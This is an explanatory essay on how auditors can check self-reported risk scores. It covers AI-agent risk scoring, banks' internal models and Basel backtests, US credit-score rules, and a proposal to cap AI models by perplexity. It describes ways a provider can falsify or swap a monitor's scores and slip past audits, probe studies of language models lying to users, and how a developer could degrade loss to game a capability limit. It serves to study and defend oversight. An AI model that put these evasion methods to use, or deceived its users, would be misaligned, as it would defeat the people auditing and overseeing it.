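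A mismatch can also be accidental, though. Godinot and colleagues also mention that companies have shared data with academics that turned out to contain errors. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which concerns companies that sell access to language models, acknowledges that a provider may serve the wrong model unintentionally. An auditor who finds a discrepancy has shown that the record is wrong but still has to establish why.

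*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how to produce false explanations systematically. Its method searches through short lists of rules for one that reproduces most of an unfair model's decisions while looking considerably fairer than the model. Testing such an explanation on new decisions may not expose it, because *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that these explanations can also fit cases outside the data used to build them. Even an explanation that matches 99% of the month's 100,000 scores leaves 1,000 unexplained, as many as the whole high tier. The problem has also reached the courts, in an Austrian dispute over a Dun & Bradstreet credit score.

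### What an auditor gains from seeing inside the model

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much internal access helps, compared with more queries or more computing power. They varied all three resources together. A small neural network, which they call a probe, played the auditor. They trained probes for every combination of resources, with 64 runs per combination, on three audit tasks:

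| | Fairness gap | Swapped responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's response to this query, or to a different one? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 to 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
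| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure | Mean absolute error | AUC | AUC |

Goyal and colleagues write AUROC for AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the classifiers, the lowest level of access gives only the yes-or-no prediction. The next adds the logit, the raw number that the model turns into a yes or a no. Further levels add the hidden layers' activations (the intermediate results of the calculation), starting with the layer nearest the output.

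The accuracy of fairness gap estimates depended mostly on data and compute. The gap can range from 0 to 1. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Detecting swapped responses was very different. To swap a response, the simulated developer searches a pool of 2,000 inputs for one that is similar to the query but gets the opposite answer with about the same confidence, then reports the model's response to that input. The equivalent with a risk score would be a provider reporting the score for deleting a test copy when an agent is about to delete the live database.

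Probes given only the predictions had an AUC of about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or amount of compute. Adding the logit raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle hidden layer added almost nothing, and the first added 0.05. Goyal and colleagues think the first layer may retain information about the input that later layers lose. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

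Even with those gains, the average AUC is only about 0.69, which is far from reliable detection. That average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which performed near chance at every level of access.

Goyal and colleagues also tested a cruder manipulation, in which the developer picks the nearest input with the opposite answer and ignores confidence. Such inputs tend to lie close to the model's decision boundary, so their logits are near zero, and the logit alone was enough to detect the manipulation almost perfectly. An auditor should therefore ask for the numerical scores and not settle for tier labels, because the scores might reveal crude manipulation, although they won't reveal careful manipulation.

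The lie detection task concerns a model that deceives its user, not a provider that deceives an auditor, but it is relevant here when a language model produces the risk ratings, as in AURA. The four language models judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive that the probes couldn't see. With 3,000 transcripts, a mid-sized probe that read only the question and the reply had an AUC between 0.78 (for Mistral) and 0.91 (for Gemma). Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. More transcripts didn't fully make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. Probes with that one hidden layer and 100 transcripts averaged 0.92, while probes with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers averaged 0.90. Probes with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98.

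The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With full access and all the data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where a user announces a harmful purpose and the model deliberately picks a wrong multiple-choice answer, the AUC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. More training data often made the transfer worse, and more access also did in some settings, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. I would expect a detector trained on last year's falsified risk scores to transfer poorly to new kinds of falsification too.

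The results for swapped responses cover one type of manipulation, tested on small classifiers with five inputs and synthetic training data. The auditors were trained probes, and a different method might do better with the same resources. But the probes learned from thousands of responses already labelled as honest or swapped, which a real auditor would rarely have. Goyal and colleagues also didn't test auditors with access to the model's weights. An auditor with the weights and the original query could run the model and compare its answer with the reported one, without a probe.

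### Why outputs reveal an average but not an origin

A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. Collecting more outputs makes the estimate more precise. The auditor can estimate calibration the same way, but also needs the outcomes.

An auditor can't tell from a single score how it was produced. A 0.1% looks the same whether the declared model calculated it, a cheaper model did, or an employee typed it in. A low score isn't suspicious in itself either, since 90% of the actions in the running example honestly receive one. To tell that a particular 0.1% is false, the auditor has to know what the declared model would have produced, which requires either the model or an independent record.

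*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) proves a general version of this. If the auditor relies on a single interface that the company controls, and the company knows the queries and the test, the company can work out answers that would pass and return those. An honest company with a compliant model could have given the same answers, so the auditor can't tell the two apart, however many queries it sends.

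The proof depends on the company controlling everything the auditor sees. Outputs from another source can still expose dishonest reporting. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers compared the data TikTok supplied through its official interface with what its public site showed and found significant discrepancies.

### Audits designed to resist manipulation

Some of the earlier theory avoided part of the problem by making simplifying assumptions. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) examines a framework in which the company must give the same answer if the auditor repeats a query, and the auditor knows what family of models the company uses. A company could still meet the consistency requirement by storing its false answers and repeating them.

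*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) describes an audit in which the auditor compares the company's answers with cases whose correct answers the auditor already knows. The auditor has to keep these cases private, because a company that has seen them can always construct answers that look both fair and honest. Even when the cases were private, simulated companies could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. With up to 5,000 cases, the gap they could hide disappeared in only one of the tasks, recognising whether a person in a photograph is smiling. Honestly reported answers contain few mistakes on that task, so false answers stand out. Predicting which of an agent's actions will do harm is much less certain, so a dishonest provider would have more room to falsify its scores.

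The revised two-source paper adds a check of the company's answers against what ordinary users see. In its simulation, a model selects women at 24% of the rate at which it selects men. To appear compliant, the company has to falsify about a third of the negative answers for women. The two sources don't record the same details, so the auditor guesses each person's gender from their first name, correctly 94.2% of the time. The auditor detects the manipulation 70% of the time when it cross-checks 127 of its 750 budgeted queries. It must estimate the error rate of the matching independently, because a company that supplies the estimate can exaggerate it until the falsified answers look like ordinary matching errors.

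Godinot and colleagues instead hide from the company which answers the auditor will check. In an ordinary audit with 400 queries, split evenly between two groups, a company can hide an excess gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. In their protocol, the auditor and the company agree on a much longer list of queries, and the company commits to an answer for each. The auditor then retrieves a random subset of the answers through a cryptographic technique that keeps the company from learning which ones the auditor took. Some of these answers are to canaries, queries whose true answers the auditor already has, for example from an ordinary customer account.

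They calculated that, on COMPAS data, a company trying to hide half of the racial gap would have to change 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 under the protocol. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rises from 68% to 90%. But for a hate speech dataset with a tiny gap and a small minority group, it rises only from 1.5% to 2.8%. Even under the protocol, the company can still falsify answers across the whole list.

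Canaries would work for risk scores too, if the auditor chooses them well. If 200 of 100,000 scores were edited, an auditor would need independent copies of about 1,500 randomly chosen scores to have a 95% chance of catching at least one edit. If all the copies came from actions that originally scored in the high tier, 14 would be enough. The auditor should copy high scores because those are the ones somebody has a reason to lower.

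### Could surprise queries or tamper-evident logs replace internal access?

A provider that doesn't want to give outsiders direct access to its model might suggest that auditors send repeated, unannounced queries through ordinary accounts. This is a good way to catch a provider using a special model for audits, as long as the queries look ordinary. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed queries and send only those to the model it claims to use.

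Tests of this kind have become quite sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for language model services that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for honest differences in settings, and counts the replies that remain very surprising. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test detected substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases when 10% of replies came from a substitute model. Its false-positive rate was at most 7% for each of 26 honest services. But in one case, where the substitute was an older release of the same model, it detected nothing even with 400 requests.

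However, the auditor has to run the claimed model to judge which outputs it would be unlikely to produce. That is possible when the developer has published the weights, as with the models in this test, but not when the scoring model is secret. A risk score is also a single number, which gives far less evidence of its source than a paragraph of text. Without the model, the auditor can still submit the same action through the audit interface and a customer account and compare the two scores. But new queries can't show whether somebody edited last month's scores, removed records or moved a threshold for a week.

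Tamper-evident logs reveal edits to past entries. In a hash chain, each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks logs by their level of protection, from unprotected to append-only, then hash-chained, then digitally signed so that outsiders can check them. Only two of the approaches it surveys offer tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

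A provider that keeps the only copy of a chain can alter an entry and rebuild everything after it, so an outside party needs to hold some of the fingerprints. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that an auditor must still trust an operator that runs its own append-only log.

Even a log that is perfectly protected against tampering can be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that signatures and hash chains can't guarantee completeness, because an unrecorded action changes none of the existing entries and every check still succeeds. It cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, while a log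 kept outside that software revealed all 28. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect.

A company that buys its risk scores from a separate provider can keep the outside log itself by storing each score as it arrives. That would expose later edits and missing records. But the company may not be a reliable record keeper, because it also benefits from low scores, which mean fewer delays and fewer reviewers to pay. If the provider also runs the agents, someone else has to keep the log.

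A log also preserves scores that were false when they were recorded, as happens if the provider uses a cheaper model from the start or scores a harmless version of the action. The most direct check is for somebody independent to run the declared version of the model on the logged inputs and compare the results with the logged scores. In the running example, recalculating a random 3,000 of the month's 100,000 scores has a 99.8% chance of including at least one of the 200 edited ones, and nobody has to judge whether any action was harmful.

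To check a reported score by recalculating it, the auditor needs inputs that the provider couldn't have altered, so the log has to cover the inputs as well as the scores. If a language model produces the scores, the same input may give a slightly different score each time, and the auditor has to measure that variation before treating a mismatch as evidence of dishonesty. The provider could also hand over a model it never deployed, although a cryptographic commitment to the model made in advance would make that harder. Whoever runs the check needs custody of the model for a few hours, but can report the number of mismatches without disclosing anything about how the model works.

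## What happened when banks were regulated by their own risk models?

Bank supervisors have long had the power to inspect the models they rely on. The Basel rules, the international standards for bank regulation, require each bank to fund itself partly with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Riskier assets require more capital, and a bank may estimate much of the risk itself if its supervisor has approved its model. Banks generally regard capital as expensive, so they gain from a low estimate, much as a company running AI agents gains from low risk scores.

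Suppose a bank has a €100 million loan to a large company, due in two and a half years, and would lose 45% of it in a default. Under the Basel II formula for corporate loans, the bank needs about €9.2 million of capital if the probability of default is 2% a year, and about €7.4 million if it is 1%. Reporting 1% instead of 2% cuts the required capital by about a fifth. The outcome of this one loan can't show which figure was right, because the loan could default or be repaid under either.

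The public can't see the full formulas in banks' risk models, but supervisors can read them, question the staff who built them and withdraw approval. That makes banking a good test of whether giving reviewers access to a formula keeps a score accurate when the company producing it has a stake in the result.

### The traffic light test

Trading models are easier to check than loan models because trading produces a gain or loss every day. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is €10 million, it should lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, and each such day is called an exception.

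The Basel backtest counts exceptions over the latest 12 months, about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce 2.5. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. If $c$ is the model's true coverage, the share of days on which losses stay within VaR, the chance of exactly $k$ exceptions is:

$$P(k) = \binom{250}{k}(1-c)^k\,c^{250-k}$$

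Adding up these probabilities gives the chance of landing in each zone:

| True coverage | Expected exceptions | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (as required) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model leaves the green zone about one year in nine. A model with 98% coverage produces twice as many exceptions as it should but stays in the green zone 44% of the time. Moving the cut-off reduces one of these errors but increases the other. If failure began at seven exceptions, accurate models would fail 1.4% of the time, but a model with 97% coverage would pass 37.5% of the time instead of 12.8%. The Basel Committee, in *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, rejected a single pass mark for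 this reason. Under that guidance, supervisors should encourage a bank in the middle zone to present more information about its model before they take action.

Market turmoil often brings several bad days in a row, so exceptions tend to come in bursts, as agents' mistakes do. Real counts therefore vary more than the table suggests.

Even with daily results, someone has to define what counts as a loss. Steady fee income, which has little to do with market risk, can hide losses that the model should have predicted. Trading during the day, which the model doesn't measure, can cause an exception. Banks therefore calculate the result twice, once from actual profit and loss and once as if the end-of-day positions had stayed unchanged. The test uses the higher count of exceptions.

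### How much a failure costs

The backtest sets the multiplier on a bank's modelled capital requirement at 1.50 in the green zone. The multiplier rises to 1.70 at five exceptions, 1.92 at nine and 2.00 in the red zone, a third above the green figure. The Committee chose these steps mainly to bring a deficient model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98% coverage. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th, which is close to the 1.13-fold increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70.

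The multiplier therefore corrects an error that the test has detected but adds little punishment. Suppose that capital equals the multiplier times the reported VaR, that results are normally distributed and that the supervisor only raises the multiplier. A bank that reported 88% of its true VaR would have 98% coverage and, averaging over the zones, could expect to hold about 4% less capital than an honest bank. A bank that reported 71% would land in the red zone four times out of five, yet could still expect to hold about 8% less. On these assumptions, the multiplier alone doesn't remove the incentive to understate VaR, and the supervisor's power to disallow the model is the stronger deterrent.

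*Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes how misreporting risk can lower a bank's capital requirements now but bring penalties later if the supervisor detects it. A bank that is short of capital this quarter may care much more about the lower requirements. The economist Sizova models a regulator that sets capital requirements and penalties together, so that truthful reporting becomes the bank's best choice.

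The traffic light test is still part of the international standard, which now calls the yellow zone amber. Capital for trading risk now depends on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, but the test still counts exceptions to one-day VaR. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* also requires tests for individual trading desks. One of these, the profit-and-loss attribution test, checks whether the daily profit or loss calculated by the risk model is close to the figure from the bank's pricing systems. Before any large loss occurs, this test can reveal that the model leaves out something important.

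### Three studies of how banks used their discretion

Defaults are rare and often come years after a bank makes its estimate, which gives banks more room to be optimistic about loans than about trades. In Germany, banks moved their portfolios to model-based requirements in stages. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, used loan-level data to compare loans under the new approach with loans that still had fixed requirements. Banks systematically under-reported risk, and those with more to gain did so more. In an earlier version, Behn and colleagues found that actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so an estimate of 1% would mean an actual rate of 1.5% to 2%.

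Bad luck could explain part of the gap, because German banks started using these models shortly before the financial crisis, but it doesn't explain why the gap was larger where banks had more to gain from under-reporting. Banks also charged higher interest rates on the loans made under the model-based approach, and Behn and colleagues infer from this that the banks knew about the extra risk and priced it in. A bank that believed its own low estimates would have had little reason to charge more.

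*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared banks' equity capital with the number of exceptions in the following quarter. An exception is a day when a bank's trading loss exceeds its own risk estimate. When equity fell, exceptions rose. The paper's first draft reported three times as many exceptions after equity fell by one standard deviation.

This evidence needs more care because falling markets both reduce a bank's equity and cause large trading losses, even if the bank isn't deliberately under-reporting risk. Begley and colleagues looked at a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly, and found further support for a causal link. Under-reporting was most frequent when risk in the whole financial system was high. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), a summary of the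 research, points out that the banks' figures were least informative when accuracy mattered most. An auditor of AI agents should likewise be careful about relying on a test from a quiet month.

A bank can lower its risk figure without falsifying any data. It can choose the approved method that gives the lowest result, or estimate future losses from a calm period in the past. The resulting figure is badly calibrated, but checking that the bank ran the approved model correctly wouldn't reveal the problem.

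In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) looked for bias without waiting for defaults. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to the same borrower and each reports its own default probability to its regulator, so differences between the reports can't come from differences between borrowers. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, even after Plosser and Santos allowed for each bank's usual level of optimism. The effect was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. In the 2014 version of the paper, they found differences in default probability of up to one percentage point across whole portfolios.

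The published study also found that low-capital banks' estimates explained loan prices less well than those of high-capital banks, which suggests that they contained less information about the borrower. An auditor could adapt this design to AI agents by having several providers score the same actions. This would show which providers gave lower scores when they or their customers had more to gain, but not which score was right.

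### Floors, benchmark portfolios and tougher approval

Supervisors responded by limiting how much low risk estimates could reduce a bank's capital requirement. The final Basel III package of 2017 introduced an output floor, which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets after each has been scaled for risk) from falling below 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard formula. If the standard formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. The European Union began phasing in the floor in January 2025, starting at 50%. The Basel package also raised the minimum default probability that a bank may use for a corporate loan to 0.05%, and ended the use of internal models for some assets, including most shareholdings.

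An output floor works even if nobody can prove that a bank under-reported. But a bank whose honest estimate is €95 billion can still gain by reporting €75 billion. The floor also penalises a bank whose loans really are safe, and gives it a reason to replace them with riskier ones that require no extra capital. The equivalent for AI agents would be a minimum level of human review that no score could reduce, such as a random 1% of low-tier actions plus every payment above a set amount.

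In a benchmark portfolio exercise, supervisors give several banks the same hypothetical set of assets and compare their results. In a Basel Committee exercise published in 2013, the capital that large banks calculated for one diversified trading portfolio ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Because the portfolio was identical, its actual risk couldn't explain any of the spread, although differences between national supervisors' rules explained some of it. European supervisors now run such comparisons every year. The comparisons reveal outliers without requiring any bank to show its formula to another, but they can't reveal an error that all the banks share. A bank that knows the test portfolios in advance could also prepare for them.

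Supervisors also re-examined models they had already approved, many of which had been in use for years. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,000 shortcomings. The corrections added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets.

### The case for keeping internal models

Fixed formulas also create bad incentives. The first Basel accord required the same capital for a loan to a sound company as for one to a struggling company, so a bank could earn more interest by lending to the struggling company without holding more capital. A model that distinguishes between the two removes that incentive, even if it somewhat underestimates the risk of both.

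Differences between banks' estimates don't necessarily indicate cheating. The Basel Committee's 2013 comparison of loan models attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in risk weights to real differences in what the banks held. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared the default probabilities that nine large US banks assigned to the same loans. They found wide disagreement, but only a few banks were systematically higher or lower than the others. However, the comparison would have given the same result if all nine had lowered their estimates by the same amount.

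More recent work suggests that some of the disagreement contains useful information. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, uses confidential supervisory data to compare lenders' estimates for the same borrower and loan. It traces the differences to the banks' credit models, incentives and private information. Loans with more of this disagreement carried higher interest margins from the start, even after controlling for borrower and loan characteristics. Forcing every bank to use one formula would remove the bias from their estimates, but also any useful knowledge held by individual banks.

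The Basel Committee never presented the backtest as conclusive. An earlier version of its *Application guidance* concedes that such tests have limited power to distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones, but defends them as better than pure judgement or a standard with no incentives. That limited defence seems right. Behn and colleagues instead suggest, based on the German data, that simpler rules might work better. Their study shows that banks exploited the models, but it is much harder to determine whether this caused more total harm than crude fixed weights would have. The output floor is a compromise between the two positions.

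### Why access alone was not enough

German supervisors had to approve a bank's loan models before the bank could use them for capital requirements, and the banks still under-reported risk. Part of the reason is that a formula consists of many choices. Each may be defensible by itself, so an inspector can agree with all of them and not notice that most lower the result. The published version of the German study, by Behn and colleagues, ends by warning that sophisticated rules can have unwanted effects if "strategic misbehavior is difficult to detect".

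The economists detected the bias without needing to read the formula. They compared estimates with defaults, exceptions with capital levels, and different banks' reports on the same loan. All three comparisons need records from many cases, and two need records from many banks. A supervisor with full access to one model but no comparable data from elsewhere would have been less able to see the pattern.

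Supervisors also have to act on what they see. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new VaR model for its Chief Investment Office, which roughly halved the office's reported risk. The office then lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. A US Senate investigation found that the bank had mentioned the change of model in its routine reports and that its supervisor hadn't followed it up.

In other cases supervisors may have had reasons to overlook problems. In *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, Mosk, Ongena and colleagues studied a 2011 exercise in which the European Banking Authority told large banks to strengthen their capital ratios. Many raised their reported capital through accounting adjustments, without a matching increase in equity or a reduction in risk. The extent of this differed greatly between countries, which suggests that some national authorities tolerated it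 at their own banks. The adjustments affected reported capital rather than risk estimates, but supervisors could overlook problems in either. An auditor who can read a provider's formula still needs outcome records, the time to analyse them and enough independence to report bad news.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI capability

AI companies are now debating whether to use a self-reported number to limit their own models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as a shared basis for safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is

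$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Better prediction means lower perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that developers minimise during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

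On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested perplexity as the shared measure and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

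A company close to such a limit would gain from a worse reading, just as a bank gains from a low risk estimate. Outsiders would also struggle to check the reading. OpenAI measured 13 of its models on held-out data from its own codebase, according to Cotra and Denain (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Comparing companies is harder still, because scores depend on each model's training data and how it divides text into tokens, as the blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki acknowledged the difficulty of such comparisons in his post.

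Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a perplexity limit would do some good, but that other ways of slowing development would do more. They consider the limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, since it is at least a concrete number. But they also point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z", and that would therefore be bad at predicting any text containing one.

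A company could raise its model's log-perplexity with a small change. Suppose a model predicts one token in a thousand almost perfectly, and its developer alters it to give those tokens a probability of one in ten billion. Log-perplexity would rise by $0.001 \times \ln(10^{10})$, or 0.023. If OpenAI's figures are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, that would cancel a year of progress at the 2022–2025 rate, or almost two months at the 2026 rate. The model could remain just as good at everything else.

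Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in detail in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that companies could game the measure with almost no downside, by changing how they train a model so that its loss gets worse while its abilities don't.

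Kaplan's other two objections concern reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from rewards. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining alone to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, and the capability scores are Anthropic's own, but the objection about gaming doesn't depend on those scores.

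Kaplan wants companies to track other measures alongside loss, including overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A perplexity figure would be harder to check than a bank's VaR in one respect. VaR is a prediction that can be compared with trading results every day, whereas perplexity doesn't predict how often a model will cause harm, so there are no exceptions to count. An auditor would have to measure the pretrained model's perplexity again on text that its developer had never seen, and look for signs that the developer had deliberately made it predict badly.

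## How do US credit and banking rules check scores whose formulas are secret?

US lenders have judged people by secret formulas for decades. FICO, the company behind the best-known credit scores, describes in general terms what goes into them but keeps the formulas secret, and no federal law requires it to publish them. The law instead gives borrowers a few facts about their own scores and pushes lenders to test the scores they use.

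### What a borrower can find out

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs the agencies that compile credit reports, chiefly Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. It covers reports used for credit, insurance and hiring, as the Congressional Research Service's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* explains. People have a right to see their file, but that right doesn't extend to "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors", according to the text in Justia's *Sec. 1681g*.

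Consumers have a separate right to request their score. According to the version of the Act on GovInfo, the agency must tell anyone who asks only for their file that they can also request a score. If they do, the agency must supply the score, the range of possible scores, the date, the name of the score's provider, and the key factors that lowered the score, in order of importance. It lists at most four factors, plus a fifth if recent credit inquiries hurt the score.

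The Act doesn't require anyone to disclose the weights or the default rate at each score, so a person who scores 640 on a scale from 300 to 850 can't tell whether 2% or 10% of people with that score fail to repay. An agency that sells another company's score doesn't have to explain it further or handle a dispute about it, but it must pass on the developer's contact details.

According to the text on GovInfo, a lender that refuses someone credit partly or wholly because of a credit report must send them a notice without being asked. The notice must give the numerical score the lender used, the range of possible scores and the key factors that affected the score. The person can also get a free copy of the report within 60 days.

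The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans lending discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age, also requires lenders to explain refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal, and it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "You didn't reach our qualifying score" is not an acceptable reason. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, but the lender needn't say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of credit history" is enough.

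### One refusal letter

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard to rate applicants' credit reports from 0 to 400 points, with a pass mark of 200. An applicant scores 155, so the lender refuses the loan and wants to list four reasons.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that denies credit based on a score can choose which reasons to give by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. It can also use another method that gives similar results.

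| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 52 | 2 | 85 | 35 |
| Card balances | 30 | 50 | 20 | 54 | 24 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 37 | 12 | 40 | 15 |
| Recent applications | 20 | 27 | 7 | 30 | 10 |
| Types of account | 30 | 36 | 6 | 36 | 6 |
| Total | 155 | 202 | 47 | 245 | 90 |

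If the lender compares the applicant with all other applicants, payment history is the biggest problem. It isn't on the list if the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, because most of them have a poor payment history too. A letter based on either comparison would be truthful, and the applicant has no way of knowing which one the lender made.

The letter does help applicants catch wrong data. If an applicant has paid off a card and the report still shows a balance of $4,800, the applicant can dispute the entry, and the agency generally has 30 days to investigate. But the letter doesn't have to state the pass mark or the points, so the applicant can't work out whether the correction would change the decision. In this example it probably wouldn't, because raising the points for card balances from 30 to 50 gives a total of 175, which is still a refusal.

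The applicant also can't confirm that the scorecard produced the 155, or that people who score 155 are bad risks. Even 10,000 such letters wouldn't show whether they are bad risks, because refused applicants have no repayment record. An examiner with access to the lender's files can more easily check whether the scorecard produced the score. Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications, the information they used to evaluate them and the refusal notices for 25 months. If the lender has also kept the version of the scorecard it used at the time, the examiner can score the same applications again.

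### When the lender can't explain its own model

A points scorecard easily produces reasons for a credit decision, but a model with thousands of interacting inputs may not. In May 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on "complex algorithms" stating that a lender may not use a model for a credit decision if the model is too opaque for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. Failing to understand the model is no defence. The circular also warned that software that explains a model after the fact gives only approximations, which the lender must be able to check for accuracy. This warning was sensible, because researchers have easily built explanations that match a model's outputs while hiding what drives them.

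In a second circular, in September 2023, the CFPB said that lenders using its sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons, can't tick the nearest box if the real reason is something else. If a lender cuts somebody's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

CFPB circulars have little legal force. They explain how the agency interprets the rules, and it can withdraw them without consulting anyone, as it did with 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons is more secure because it is in the statute and in Regulation B, neither of which has an exception for complicated models.

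The CFPB amended Regulation B in a final rule published on April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule abolishes the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and adds conditions for special lending programs aimed at disadvantaged groups. None of these changes affects the refusal notice.

Losing the effects test matters a good deal for secret scores because the test let outsiders begin a challenge using outcomes alone. They could challenge a practice that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender had meant no harm. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* traces the test's language back to 1977. The lender then had to show that the practice met a legitimate business need, and the natural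 way to do that for a credit score is to show evidence that it predicts repayment. The test therefore gave lenders a reason to disclose their validation work without disclosing the formula.

According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had stopped using the test in supervision and enforcement before the rule was final, and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. That evidence is in emails, design documents and the model itself, all of which companies keep secret. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and in 2015 the Supreme Court allowed claims under that law based on effects.

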